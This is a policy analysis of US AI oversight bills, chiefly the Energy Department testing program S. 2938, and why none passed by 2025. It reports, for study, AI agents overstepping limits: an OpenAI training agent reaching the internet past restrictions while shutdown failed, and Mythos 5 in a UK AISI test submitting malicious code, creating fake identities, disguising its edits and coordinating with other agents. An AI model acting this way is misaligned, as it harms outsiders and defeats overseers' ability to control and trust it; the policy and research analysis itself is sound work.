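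Where feasible, the program would also arrange independent outside assessments and blind evaluations. The bill does not explain what evaluators would be blind to. Keeping them from knowing whose model they were testing could prevent favoritism, but it would not stop a model from recognizing a test and behaving better than usual.

The department would give each company a formal report on its model's risks and safety measures. It would also recommend containment protocols, contingency plans and other ways to reduce the risks it found. Containment is the measure most clearly needed in the case of the runaway agent, but developers would not have to follow the recommendations.

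Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. If the department took its full 90 days to set up the program, it would have 270 days to test models and write the plan. The plan would have to do the following:

- summarize the test results, including what they showed about scheming, self-replication and AI systems that automate AI development;
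- recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on those results;
- outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically and continuously;
- suggest whether oversight needs more money, a new office or a new agency;
- assess whether the tested systems might escape human oversight or threaten humanity's existence, and set out options for dealing with the most urgent cases.

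The senators kept the idea of licensing and would have the department work out what a license should require, which their 2023 framework had left open. The secretary would update the plan at least once a year.

The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", and these must include "potential nationalization". *Reason* magazine called this ominous. The clause requires the department to study nationalization but gives nobody the power to seize a company, which would take another act of Congress. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomed the clause as a sign that the sponsors took superintelligence seriously. Governments plan for many emergencies they hope to avoid, and studying this one is reasonable. Still, naming nationalization as the only example was bound to reduce Republican support for the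 bill, and the department could have considered it under the words "other strategic measures".

The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill provides no money, unlike Romney's bill and even the modest House bill on the AI Safety Institute. It also gives the department no special authority to hire technical staff. The Energy Department could use its existing computers and scientists, but only by taking them from other work. A program that must outdo sophisticated attackers in testing every frontier model would probably need its own budget within months.

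### Testing first and regulating later

The sponsors wanted Congress to make regulatory decisions "on the basis of empirical testing", in the bill's words. MIRI summarized the aim as "understanding today so that we can take action tomorrow". This answers a serious objection to the 2023 framework. Amodei had warned that regulation would be a rubber stamp until officials could measure the risks. Under S. 2938, nobody would have to certify a model as safe before the tests were reliable.

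A compulsory program would also produce better evidence than a voluntary one. Officials could give every frontier model the same tests, whereas the most worrying developer might opt out of a voluntary program. Hawley and Blumenthal argued in their 2026 letter asking for a vote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender reported.

This approach would delay any binding response. If the department found in its third month that a model readily escaped its restrictions, it could warn the company and Congress, but the company could release the model anyway. Congress would get the full plan some months later and would then need to pass another law. An emergency power limited to delaying a release for a few weeks, while Congress or a court considered the evidence, would have reduced the danger without creating a general licensing system.

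Tests before release also miss some problems. According to Biometric Update, Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI has argued that such testing "is important, but it is not enough", and that officials also need reports of what goes wrong afterwards. The bill carefully defines an adverse AI incident but would not require developers to report one. The department could ask a company about incidents if it needed the information for its tests, but it would first have to know that there was something to ask about.

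MIRI found a similar gap before release, because developers would not have to tell the department when they began training a model or using one internally. The energy secretary could request information about a covered model at those stages, but might not know that the model existed. MIRI also wanted the permanent plan to address superintelligence developed abroad, probably through international agreements. It still supported the bill as a first step, and so did Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president called it "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" (MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*).

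### Weights, open models and hidden regulation

The most practical objection is that a government collection of every leading model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. As FAI pointed out, a model that cost billions of dollars to develop fits on a thumb drive. Hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in the 2020 SolarWinds attack, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

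The department has more secure systems than its business networks, and the bill calls for classified testing. But the bill does not require officials to keep the weights on classified systems, and even a well-guarded extra copy adds to the risk of theft. The bill lets officials request weights but does not oblige them to, so they could test a model on the developer's premises or on an isolated machine that both sides control. Congress should make such testing the normal method. The security objection would then no longer be a good reason to reject the program.

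In *Review*, a post on a blog about chemical plant security, Coyle (2025) objected that nothing in the bill would stop the department from sharing the information it received, including under the Freedom of Information Act. The objection overlooks existing law, which already exempts trade secrets and classified material from public requests. Companies would still have reason to want explicit protection. The 2024 bills on the AI Safety Institute offered it, even though they did not require anyone to hand over information.

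Publishing an open model's weights counts as deployment, so the publisher would have to join the program first. This is a much lighter burden than a license requiring the publisher to be able to recall the model. But a test that leads only to a report protects the public least when the model is open, because the department could not stop publication whatever the test showed, and nobody can take the weights back afterwards.

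Foreign open models would also be hard to cover. The department could download published weights and test them without anyone's permission, but it could hardly make a developer in China hand over its training data. An American company that hosted an unmodified foreign model for customers might not count as a developer, and then the ban on deployment would not apply to it.

Coyle also called the program "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into an active one, and noted that the bill does not prohibit the department from regulating. Coyle is right that the program is a form of regulation, since it imposes a duty to hand over information, with large fines for refusal. But an agency needs authority from Congress to regulate, and a bill does not grant that authority just by not prohibiting regulation. Under S. 2938, the energy secretary could not even change the compute threshold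 alone. A new definition would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution, which goes through the same steps as a bill.

The program could still make regulation more likely later, since the department would have to recommend licensing requirements whatever it found. A more neutral bill would have had the department assess whether licensing was justified. Some supporters plainly hoped that licensing would prove justified. MIRI valued the program partly as a precedent for imposing costs on AI development when necessary.

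FAI argued that the creation of CAISI had already settled the debate in favor of voluntary testing, which it called "a healthy equilibrium". It wanted Congress to fund CAISI's work with companies that agreed to take part. Voluntary testing has advantages, because engineers who trust the testers will explain things that no official would know to ask about. However, the administration created CAISI without a vote in Congress, so its creation could not settle the question for Congress. A compulsory program also matters most for companies that would otherwise refuse testing, and more funding for voluntary tests would not bring them in.

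### Referral to the Commerce Committee

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, although the Energy Department would do all the work and the Senate has a separate energy committee. Senate rules assign a bill by its main subject, and this one mainly restricts the sale of a technology.

The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired. He wanted a "light" regulatory touch and had just introduced a bill that would let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). Hawley did not sit on the committee, so he could not offer his bill there as an amendment to another bill. By June 2026 Hawley's bill had gained a second cosponsor, a Tennessee Republican, but Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral to committee as the latest action.

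## What each proposal would do about a loss of control

Two incidents in 2026 show what a federal body might have to deal with. In July, an AI agent that a British government institute was testing attacked a real software project. In September, a model that OpenAI was still training gained internet access it was not supposed to have. A more familiar danger is that a released model could help someone make a pathogen.

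This section assumes that all four proposals had become law, that their offices were fully working, that the developers were American companies, and that every model had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. Whether a proposal would have helped then depends on whether it covers the model, whether it names the risk, how officials would find out about the loss of control, and what they could order. The proposals date from 2023 and 2024 and the events from 2026, but senators had already heard about the risk. In May 2023, Altman told them that regulators should test whether models can get out into the wild.

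### A model in training reaches the internet

On September 20, 2026, OpenAI was training an agent to search for information. The agent was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

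Although the model only consulted a chatbot, the incident was serious because OpenAI's safety argument for the training run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI had also tightened its controls a month earlier, following the July incident in which thousands of its agents got out of their test environment and hundreds of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). After the September breach, OpenAI stopped the run and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

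Romney's bill, S. 5616, would probably have missed this incident. Nobody outside OpenAI was using the model, so the bill may not have covered it, and a review could not have begun until the company gave notice of a release.

The bill's cybersecurity standards might have done more good. A standard could have required developers to cut training systems off from the internet, and the review office could have set up ways to verify that they did. However, officials focused on theft may check carefully who can get into a system and neglect what a model inside it can reach. The doubt about coverage also applies here, because only developers of covered models would have had to follow the standards.

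The Energy Department bill, S. 2938, fits the incident much better. The agent operated beyond the scope its operators intended, which is enough to count as a "loss-of-control scenario" under the bill. A company could still dispute whether the bill covered the model. The bill applies to a system that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a model partway through its first training run might not have crossed the threshold yet. The system must also be for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and a company might argue that it never meant to sell an experimental model. That argument would be weak if the company used the experiment to build its products.

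Finding out about an incident would be harder for the department, because the bill doesn't require anyone to report one. OpenAI published its report on September 25, five days after the breach. The energy secretary could partly fix this by asking every developer for a regular list of incidents, since the bill lets the department demand information "necessary to carry out the program". A company that refused would face the bill's daily fines if it lost a dispute over whether the information was necessary.

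Once informed, the department could have recommended better containment, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop training. The company's pause went further than anything the energy secretary could have required. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also monitors all internal use of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A regulator might well want to require these measures.

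Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework handles reporting better, because a licensed developer would need an adverse incident reporting program. The senators did not define an adverse incident, but their plan for a public database lists "significant adverse incidents" separately from failures that cause harm, which suggests that an incident can be significant without hurting anyone. That weakens the argument OpenAI could have made that its agent's questions harmed nobody. The licensing body could presumably have suspended the company's license, if the company needed one at that stage.

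The bills on the AI Safety Institute would have offered help to companies that wanted it. The Senate institute bill called for voluntary standards for testing "partially trained" models, and for "blue-teaming", in which outside specialists look for weaknesses in an organization's defenses and suggest repairs. A good blue team might have found the gap before the agent did, but OpenAI would have had to ask for one, and the institute could not have required the repairs.

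Since these proposals were written, opinion has shifted on when officials should check a model. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, argues that evaluation before release is necessary but cannot be the main means of control. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent, but the most worrying behavior emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The think tank therefore wants staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization.

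Eight days after the September breach, OpenAI took a similar view of training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. None of the four proposals clearly contains such a requirement. A licensing body could impose one if companies needed a license to train, but the 2023 framework didn't settle whether they would.

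### An agent attacks a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government. In July 2026, it ran a security challenge in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten of the 122 runs, which involved seven models, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also records. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

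In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. The agent also left public messages for other agents working on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

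The testers had deliberately given this agent internet access, so it did not break out of anything. They had also switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse and had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led it to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits, but it behaved the same way in other runs when it had everything it needed. The behavior began on July 25. UK AISI received its first alert on July 28 and ended all the runs within an hour.

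These conditions may be less artificial than they look. UK AISI stresses that the public cannot get the models in this configuration, but Transformer, writing about the Hugging Face attack, points out that AI companies also run models internally without such filters.

S. 5616 would have covered the danger as a cyber risk if the developer planned to release the model to Americans. If officials had found the risk "insufficiently mitigated", they could have banned the release, the strongest response to this case among the four proposals.

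They might not have found it, though, because the bill measured risk by what "a person" could do without a frontier model. That measure fits cases where a criminal wants help with an attack. In the British test, nobody wanted an attack, and the agent chose one as a way to finish its task. A developer might satisfy the office with a filter that refuses criminals' requests. The filter might also stop an agent from attacking on its own initiative, but a test of what criminals can do would not show whether it does.

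In a follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the challenge in simulation and compared the model's actions with its answers to their questions. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies. An examiner who only asked the model whether an attack was wrong could therefore have got the right answer but learned little about how it would behave.

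S. 2938 would require the Energy Department to collect data on this kind of conduct. The agent went beyond the scope of its task, and the bill counts failed attempts, so the conduct would qualify even though the maintainer refused the code. The fake identities, perhaps the most alarming part of the story, would not by themselves meet the bill's definition of scheming. That definition covers deceiving "human designers or operators", and the maintainer was neither. Congress should extend the definition to cover deceiving outsiders, since an agent that manipulates strangers to get its work done is dangerous even if it is honest with its owner.

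The incident also exposes a risk in the Energy program. The department's testers would have to imitate sophisticated attackers, so they would often run powerful models under conditions like those in the British test. S. 2938 doesn't require them to contain these experiments. After the incident, UK AISI decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. An added sentence in the bill could require the same precautions of the Energy Department.

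S. 5616 and S. 2938 could both delay outside testing of models. They define deployment to include giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, which could cover lending it to an evaluator such as UK AISI. Under S. 5616, Romney's bill, a developer might have had to finish its own evaluation and notify Commerce before independent experts could look at the model. Under S. 2938, it would have to be in the Energy program first. A company that kept the weights on its own servers could argue that the model had never left its custody, but an explicit exemption for evaluators would be safer than relying on that argument.

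The British test is also the best evidence for the institute bills. Anthropic and OpenAI let a government body test their models with the filters off, though no law required it. The Senate bill's testing priorities included autonomous cyberattacks, so an American institute might have run a very similar test, and the House bill's center could have run one as research.

An American institute would also have needed to warn the victims quickly, as UK AISI did when it contacted GitHub, which hosted the project, and the other affected parties it had identified. The Senate bill's secrecy clause covered confidential material that a company provided. The clause probably did not cover the institute's own record of an attack, but a company might have objected that the record revealed how its model worked. Congress should not leave officials to settle that question during an attack.

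The 2023 framework would have let the licensing body examine the developer's testing and incident reports. The right to sue under the framework would have added little, because a maintainer who spots and rejects malicious code suffers hardly any damage.

### A released model helps someone make a pathogen

In this case, a man with no laboratory training gets useful instructions from a public chatbot. S. 5616 was meant to prevent this kind of misuse, and the office it proposed could have stopped the chatbot's release.

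The office would have had much less power to act if the danger came to light only afterwards. The bill did not expressly let officials reopen a finished review or recall a model, and it did not require the company to report that a user had got past its safeguards. The office could have examined the next version more closely, and the attorney general could have gone to court if the company had broken one of the bill's requirements.

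Under S. 2938, Energy Department testers would probably find that the model gave dangerous help, but the company could leave it on the market. The institute bills would have let officials test for such help only with the company's cooperation. Under the 2023 framework, a regulator could have demanded incident reports and reconsidered the license. Victims could also have sued, though a lawsuit would not undo the harm of an epidemic.

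Still, the proposals handle misuse better than the other two cases, because release is a sensible time to check for it. Unless someone steals the model, outsiders can't use it until the company gives them access, whereas a loss of control doesn't have to wait for any comparable step.

### The results compared

| Proposal | Model in training reaches the internet | Agent attacks a software project | Released model helps make a pathogen | How officials would learn | Strongest order |
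|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 licensing framework | Developer covered; risk not named | Developer covered; risk not named | Developer covered; risk not named | Incident reports and audits | Probably refusal or loss of a license, though the text does not say |
| Senate institute bill (S. 4178) | Only by consent; risk not named | Only by consent; named as a cyber capability | Only by consent; biological threats named | Voluntary tests and public information | None |
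| House institute bill (H.R. 9497) | Only by consent; risk not named | Only by consent; risk not named | Only by consent; misuse named in general terms | Voluntary tests and research | None |
| Commerce review office (S. 5616) | Probably not covered | Covered if the developer plans a US release; counts as a cyber risk | Covered and named | The developer's own test results | Ban on a release |
| Energy testing program (S. 2938) | Probably covered; named | Covered; named | Covered; named in part | The department's tests and its requests for information | Hand over the model and data; no release for a developer that refuses |

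A new bill could combine S. 5616's power to ban a release with S. 2938's attention to loss of control. But Congress could improve S. 2938 considerably without adding that power, by requiring developers to report serious incidents promptly, as some bills from 2026 would.

Voluntary disclosure has been patchy. Kahn reported that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which its agents had acted on the internet without permission, some affecting government websites. TechRadar reported that the company had kept quiet for weeks about agents that hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment. The point is fair, though it also serves OpenAI's interests, and a law that required reporting would have to set the standard.

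### Defining loss of control in a statute

A definition of loss of control should be broad enough to cover the events officials need to know about, but narrow enough not to overwhelm them with ordinary software faults. The incidents of 2026 are a good test of how broad the definition should be.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the strictest definition of loss of control in common use, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. Neither incident meets it, because OpenAI stopped its training run and UK AISI ended its test. The definition describes a catastrophe well, but it would be close to useless as the trigger for a report, since by the time a company had to call the government there might be nothing anyone could do.

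California set a different limit in its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Neither 2026 incident would clearly qualify, because nobody was reported hurt and Mythos 5 directed its deception at a stranger rather than its developer. The injury requirement prevents trivial reports, but it also excludes the near misses that officials could learn from with the least harm.

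At the other extreme, Transformer called the Hugging Face attack a textbook loss of control, and defined the term as an AI acting autonomously "in ways unintended by its developers or operators". This definition covers both incidents, but it also covers a coding agent that deletes the wrong file. The definition in S. 2938 is also too broad, which would be a bigger problem if Congress attached a reporting duty to it. A company running millions of agents could owe the government thousands of reports a day, and officials might not read the one about the agent that reached the internet.

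Hostile aims would make a poor legal test for loss of control, though some people would reserve the term for AIs that have them. A regulator would have to prove the model's aims, and the developer could answer that the model thought it was in a simulation. The distinction between hostile aims and unintended behavior is still useful for understanding what happened with the Hugging Face agent. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agent was "rogue" in the sense that its behavior went far beyond what OpenAI intended. He did not mean that it had developed malicious goals.

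UK AISI could not be sure when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Lawmakers should likewise define a loss of control by what the system did.

They would then have to decide what standard to judge the conduct by. A broken instruction is the easiest to prove, but UK AISI had not told its agent to avoid outsiders, so the agent arguably broke no instruction when it attacked them. A law based only on explicit rules would also favor developers who wrote few of them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) uses a broader standard, whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given, and the attack fails that standard. It would be harder to apply in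 court, because the company would usually be the best witness to its own intentions and might describe them differently if it faced a fine.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI avoids some of this difficulty by focusing on the people in charge. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI's incident fits fairly well, since the automatic shutdown failed. The British incident is harder to classify, because the testers could stop the agent within an hour once they knew about it, but they did not know for three days. A definition for American law should therefore include cases where nobody noticed in time, since the ability to switch off a system is of little use to people who don't know they have a reason to.

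The wording of a definition affects what companies do inside their laboratories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California and European requirements, lists loss of control beside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and harmful manipulation. But its process for assessing and reducing these risks applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. OpenAI says elsewhere that its practices go beyond its legal duties. Other developers' practices may not, so a federal definition should expressly include training and internal use.

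No single definition will suit every purpose, because a mistaken report costs a company an afternoon and a mistaken ban could cost it a product. For reporting, Congress could list kinds of conduct that an engineer can recognize without guessing at motives:

- An AI system reaches a network, account or computer that its operator had closed to it.
- It attacks or deceives people outside the organization without authorization.
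- It copies itself, or keeps running after an order to stop.
- It disables the tools that people use to monitor it.

That list would include both incidents but not a chatbot that writes 300 words instead of 200. Some minor events would still qualify, such as an agent turning off a log because it slows the work down. Companies could send those in a monthly summary and report urgently only when an agent had affected outsiders or resisted correction.

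A power to halt training or block a release needs a stricter test. Officials should have to show that the developer cannot reliably stop the system, or cannot detect when it needs stopping, and that serious harm could follow. Congress should write that test into the statute, but it could leave the reporting list to the agency, which would need to revise it as new kinds of model misbehavior appear.

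## Why no bill passed by the end of 2025

None of the four proposals had reached a vote of the full House or Senate by the end of 2025. Only the two AI Safety Institute bills had passed committee.

| Proposal | Introduced | Committee approval | Floor vote | Time left in that Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 licensing framework | Never; announced September 8, 2023 | None | None | Almost 16 months |
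| Senate institute bill (S. 4178) | April 18, 2024 | July 31, 2024 | None | Eight and a half months |
| House institute bill (H.R. 9497) | September 9, 2024 | September 11, 2024 | None | Under four months |
| Commerce review office (S. 5616) | December 19, 2024 | None | None | 15 days |
| Energy testing program (S. 2938) | September 29, 2025 | None | None | 15 months |

The strictness of the bills can't fully explain why none passed. The mildest proposals went furthest, which is consistent with members being wary of regulation, but even the institute bills failed.

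In 2025 Congress passed a bill that does bind companies, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes online platforms remove nonconsensual intimate images when a victim asks. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved it by voice vote on July 31, 2024, at the same meeting as the Senate institute bill, according to Hill Heat's *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee* (2024). It then lapsed at the end of that year along with the institute bills. The act addressed a harm with identifiable victims and created no new federal body, and Cruz, who led the opposition to the institute bill, was one of its lead sponsors.

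The committee also approved bills that day on AI education, AI training for small businesses and a public awareness campaign. Fear of a regulator does little to explain why none of them became law before the Congress ended.

### Too little time

Romney's group introduced S. 5616 so late in the 2023–2024 Congress that its failure is almost no evidence of what other senators thought of it. It is more significant that the four sponsors who stayed in the Senate did not reintroduce it in 2025, when they would have had two years to work on it.

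The institute bills were also short of time. Axios (2024) reported that Congress had 24 legislative days left after the November 2024 election. Democrats wanted to use them mainly to confirm President Biden's judges. Republicans had won the Senate and had little reason to make a deal before they took control.

The U.S. Congress record lists Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, who decided what the Senate voted on, as a cosponsor of the institute bill. But if any senator objected to quick passage, Schumer would have needed 60 votes. All 51 Democrats and their allies, plus the bill's four Republican sponsors, would have given him 55. He might well have found five more, since the bill had broad support, but trying would have used up several of the remaining days.

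The committee was partly responsible for the shortage of time. It postponed its markup several times, and Cantwell then took 140 days to formally report the approved bill. She did so on December 18, the day Congress passed the annual defense act without including it. The sponsors may have been counting on adding their text to that act, in which case a formal report would have seemed unimportant.

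Lack of time does not explain why neither of the other two proposals became law. Hawley and Blumenthal had almost 16 months to turn their framework into a bill and never did, and Congress still had a year to pass S. 2938 when 2025 ended.

### Cruz and the Senate Commerce Committee

All three Senate bills went to the Commerce Committee. Cantwell, who chaired the committee in 2024, wanted the institute bill to pass, but Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, did not. The day before the markup, Axios (2024) reported that Cruz had filed dozens of amendments. One would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on the policies in Biden's executive order on AI and required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department. No other senator supported that amendment.

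Cruz gave his reasons at the markup, in remarks the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He accused large AI companies of "regulatory capture", which he called "a tale as old as time". He argued that they exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud a new bureaucracy that shields them from competition.

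The sponsors could cite endorsements from AI companies as proof that the bill was moderate, but Cruz saw such endorsements as a sign of regulatory capture. His theory fits licensing better than the bill he opposed, because a voluntary institute cannot keep competitors out of a market, although large companies might still steer its standards in their favor.

Cruz went further on November 21, in a letter to the attorney general published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He asked for records on whether a British research nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had registered as a foreign agent. He also described AI safety policy as a route to government control of speech. The "risks" he listed were disinformation, bias and harm to the environment. He had some basis for raising the issue of speech, since the Senate bill included work on detecting AI-generated content. But he did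 not mention loss of control or biological weapons, and an opponent of the bill ought to have addressed at least biological weapons, which were among its testing priorities.

Supporters still expected legislation to pass. Obernolte said he was "highly confident" that at least part of it would move, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, and Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had just added his name to the Senate bill. Supporters hoped to attach it to the defense bill. Most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has passed that way, as Kraus observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026), so a bill left out of the defense act had few other chances.

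Negotiators on the fiscal year 2025 defense bill published their final text on December 7, 2024, and left out many AI bills, according to the National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). The AI provisions they kept mostly required defense agencies to start pilot programs, and the law firm Mintz (2024) expected no others to pass in that Congress.

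On December 10, 2024, Schumer blamed Senate Republicans. He said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed that the committees should try to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that the Republicans "chose to walk away" after the election (Congressional Record, 2024). Schumer had an interest in blaming the other party, though he also thanked two Republicans, Young and Rounds, for their help. Two days later, Axios (2024) instead reported that a few Republican hold-outs, including Cruz, had kept several AI measures out of must-pass legislation. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach.

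That account fits what Cruz had said in public since July and is the best-supported explanation for why the Senate institute bill failed. Young insisted nobody had offered "a substantive objection" and said he was happy to rename the institute. But a new name would not have met Cruz's complaint, and other Republicans thought the institute's mandate was too broad, according to Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024).

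It is less clear why House leaders never scheduled H.R. 9497. Foster, the Illinois Democrat, told NOTUS that Republicans resisted anything that might cost money or that opponents could "portray as regulation". But the bill's $10 million was tiny by federal standards, and Obernolte, Lucas and other Republicans supported the bill. The leaders may have left the matter to the defense bill's negotiators.

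Cruz became the committee's chair in January 2025, which let him decide whether S. 2938 would get a hearing. It did not get one that year. The bill had no sponsor on the committee until Blackburn signed on in March 2026, as Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) reported. There is no public evidence that Cruz decided to block it, but he had called the 2024 bills a first step toward "heavy-handed" European regulation and was unlikely to make time for a compulsory testing program.

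### What the companies wanted

In October 2024, more than 60 companies and organizations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to the leaders of both chambers in support of the institute bills. They asked Congress to make the institute permanent before the end of the year and to fund its testing of models before release. ITI, a technology trade association, and ARI, a safety advocacy group, organized the letter (ITI and ARI, 2024). The bills failed despite the support of the leading AI companies.

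Companies were more divided on licensing. At the 2023 hearings, OpenAI and Microsoft backed it, while IBM and Nvidia mainly preferred existing regulators. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that by mid-2025 Google and OpenAI wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states. A company can want that and a federal license too, but the measure then before Congress would have restrained the states without creating a federal regulator.

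The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, signed the 2024 letter and then urged senators to keep a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Anthropic also signed the letter but opposed the moratorium, Quartz reported. Most of the industry could accept voluntary federal testing, but companies disagreed about how much binding law should accompany it.

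There is much better evidence of lobbying over the moratorium than over the bills on catastrophic risk. Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes a powerful coalition of technology companies, backed by the White House's AI chief. One campaigner, Nathan Leamer, ran a group financed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leamer visited the White House shortly before Trump endorsed the second attempt at a moratorium, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

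No comparable record connects particular companies to the failure of S. 5616 or S. 2938. Chemical Facility Security News said the industry's opposition might stop S. 2938, but did not name a company. The campaign group Demand Progress (2025) told Schumer that large technology companies tend to lose public votes, while their power "behind closed doors is immense". Such private influence could explain why a bill stalled in committee without a hearing, but Cruz's own convictions could explain it equally well.

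The companies failed to get the institute bill passed in 2024, and those that wanted the moratorium failed twice in 2025. Each time they needed many members of Congress to agree on something new. Stopping a bill takes only an unwilling chair or a few determined senators, so if companies did oppose S. 2938, they would not have needed great influence to stop it.

### Two presidents

Biden's executive order and the new institute gave supporters of federal oversight part of what they wanted without a vote. This probably made a statute seem less urgent in early 2024, though no member appears to have given it as a reason for waiting. After the election, supporters could no longer rely on either measure, because Trump had promised to repeal the order and the institute might have been shut down as a result.

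Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The following month, Obernolte told a hearing, "We're going to try again this year" (Baksh, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*, 2025). Young had made a similar promise. But Young and Cantwell didn't reintroduce their bill until February 2026 (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026), and Obernolte didn't reintroduce his until June 2026.

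Neither timing nor party easily explains this delay, since Young and Obernolte were in the majority in 2025 and a new Congress had just begun. They may have been waiting to learn what the administration wanted from the institute, which it renamed in June 2025 and later agreed to put into law. This is a guess, but it would explain why they acted in 2026.

The president was a more serious obstacle to a bill that would give the government power over companies. Trump wanted American AI companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as his December 2025 order on state laws put it. He does not seem to have threatened to veto S. 2938, but he did not need to, because the bill was stuck in committee. His revocation of Biden's order had made a statute more necessary for anyone who wanted oversight, but also less likely to pass.

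### The fight over state AI laws

The largest fight over AI in Congress in 2025 was about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress often preempts state rules by replacing them with a national rule, but the main proposal in 2025 was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that would apply whether or not Congress passed rules of its own.

House Republicans put the moratorium into their budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. The House Commerce Committee approved it in May. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called it an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech", according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). The National Conference of State Legislatures warned that the moratorium might break the Byrd Rule, which limits reconciliation bills to spending and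 revenue.

The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Cruz's Senate version of the moratorium would let states use a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years. Cantwell argued that a loophole in the wording also endangered the states' share of $42 billion in broadband grants. Cruz's home state, Texas, had just enacted a broad AI law, so it might have lost money under his plan.

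Blackburn, who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and privacy, first negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy. The deal collapsed during a long session of votes on amendments, and Blackburn joined Cantwell and others in proposing to strike the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

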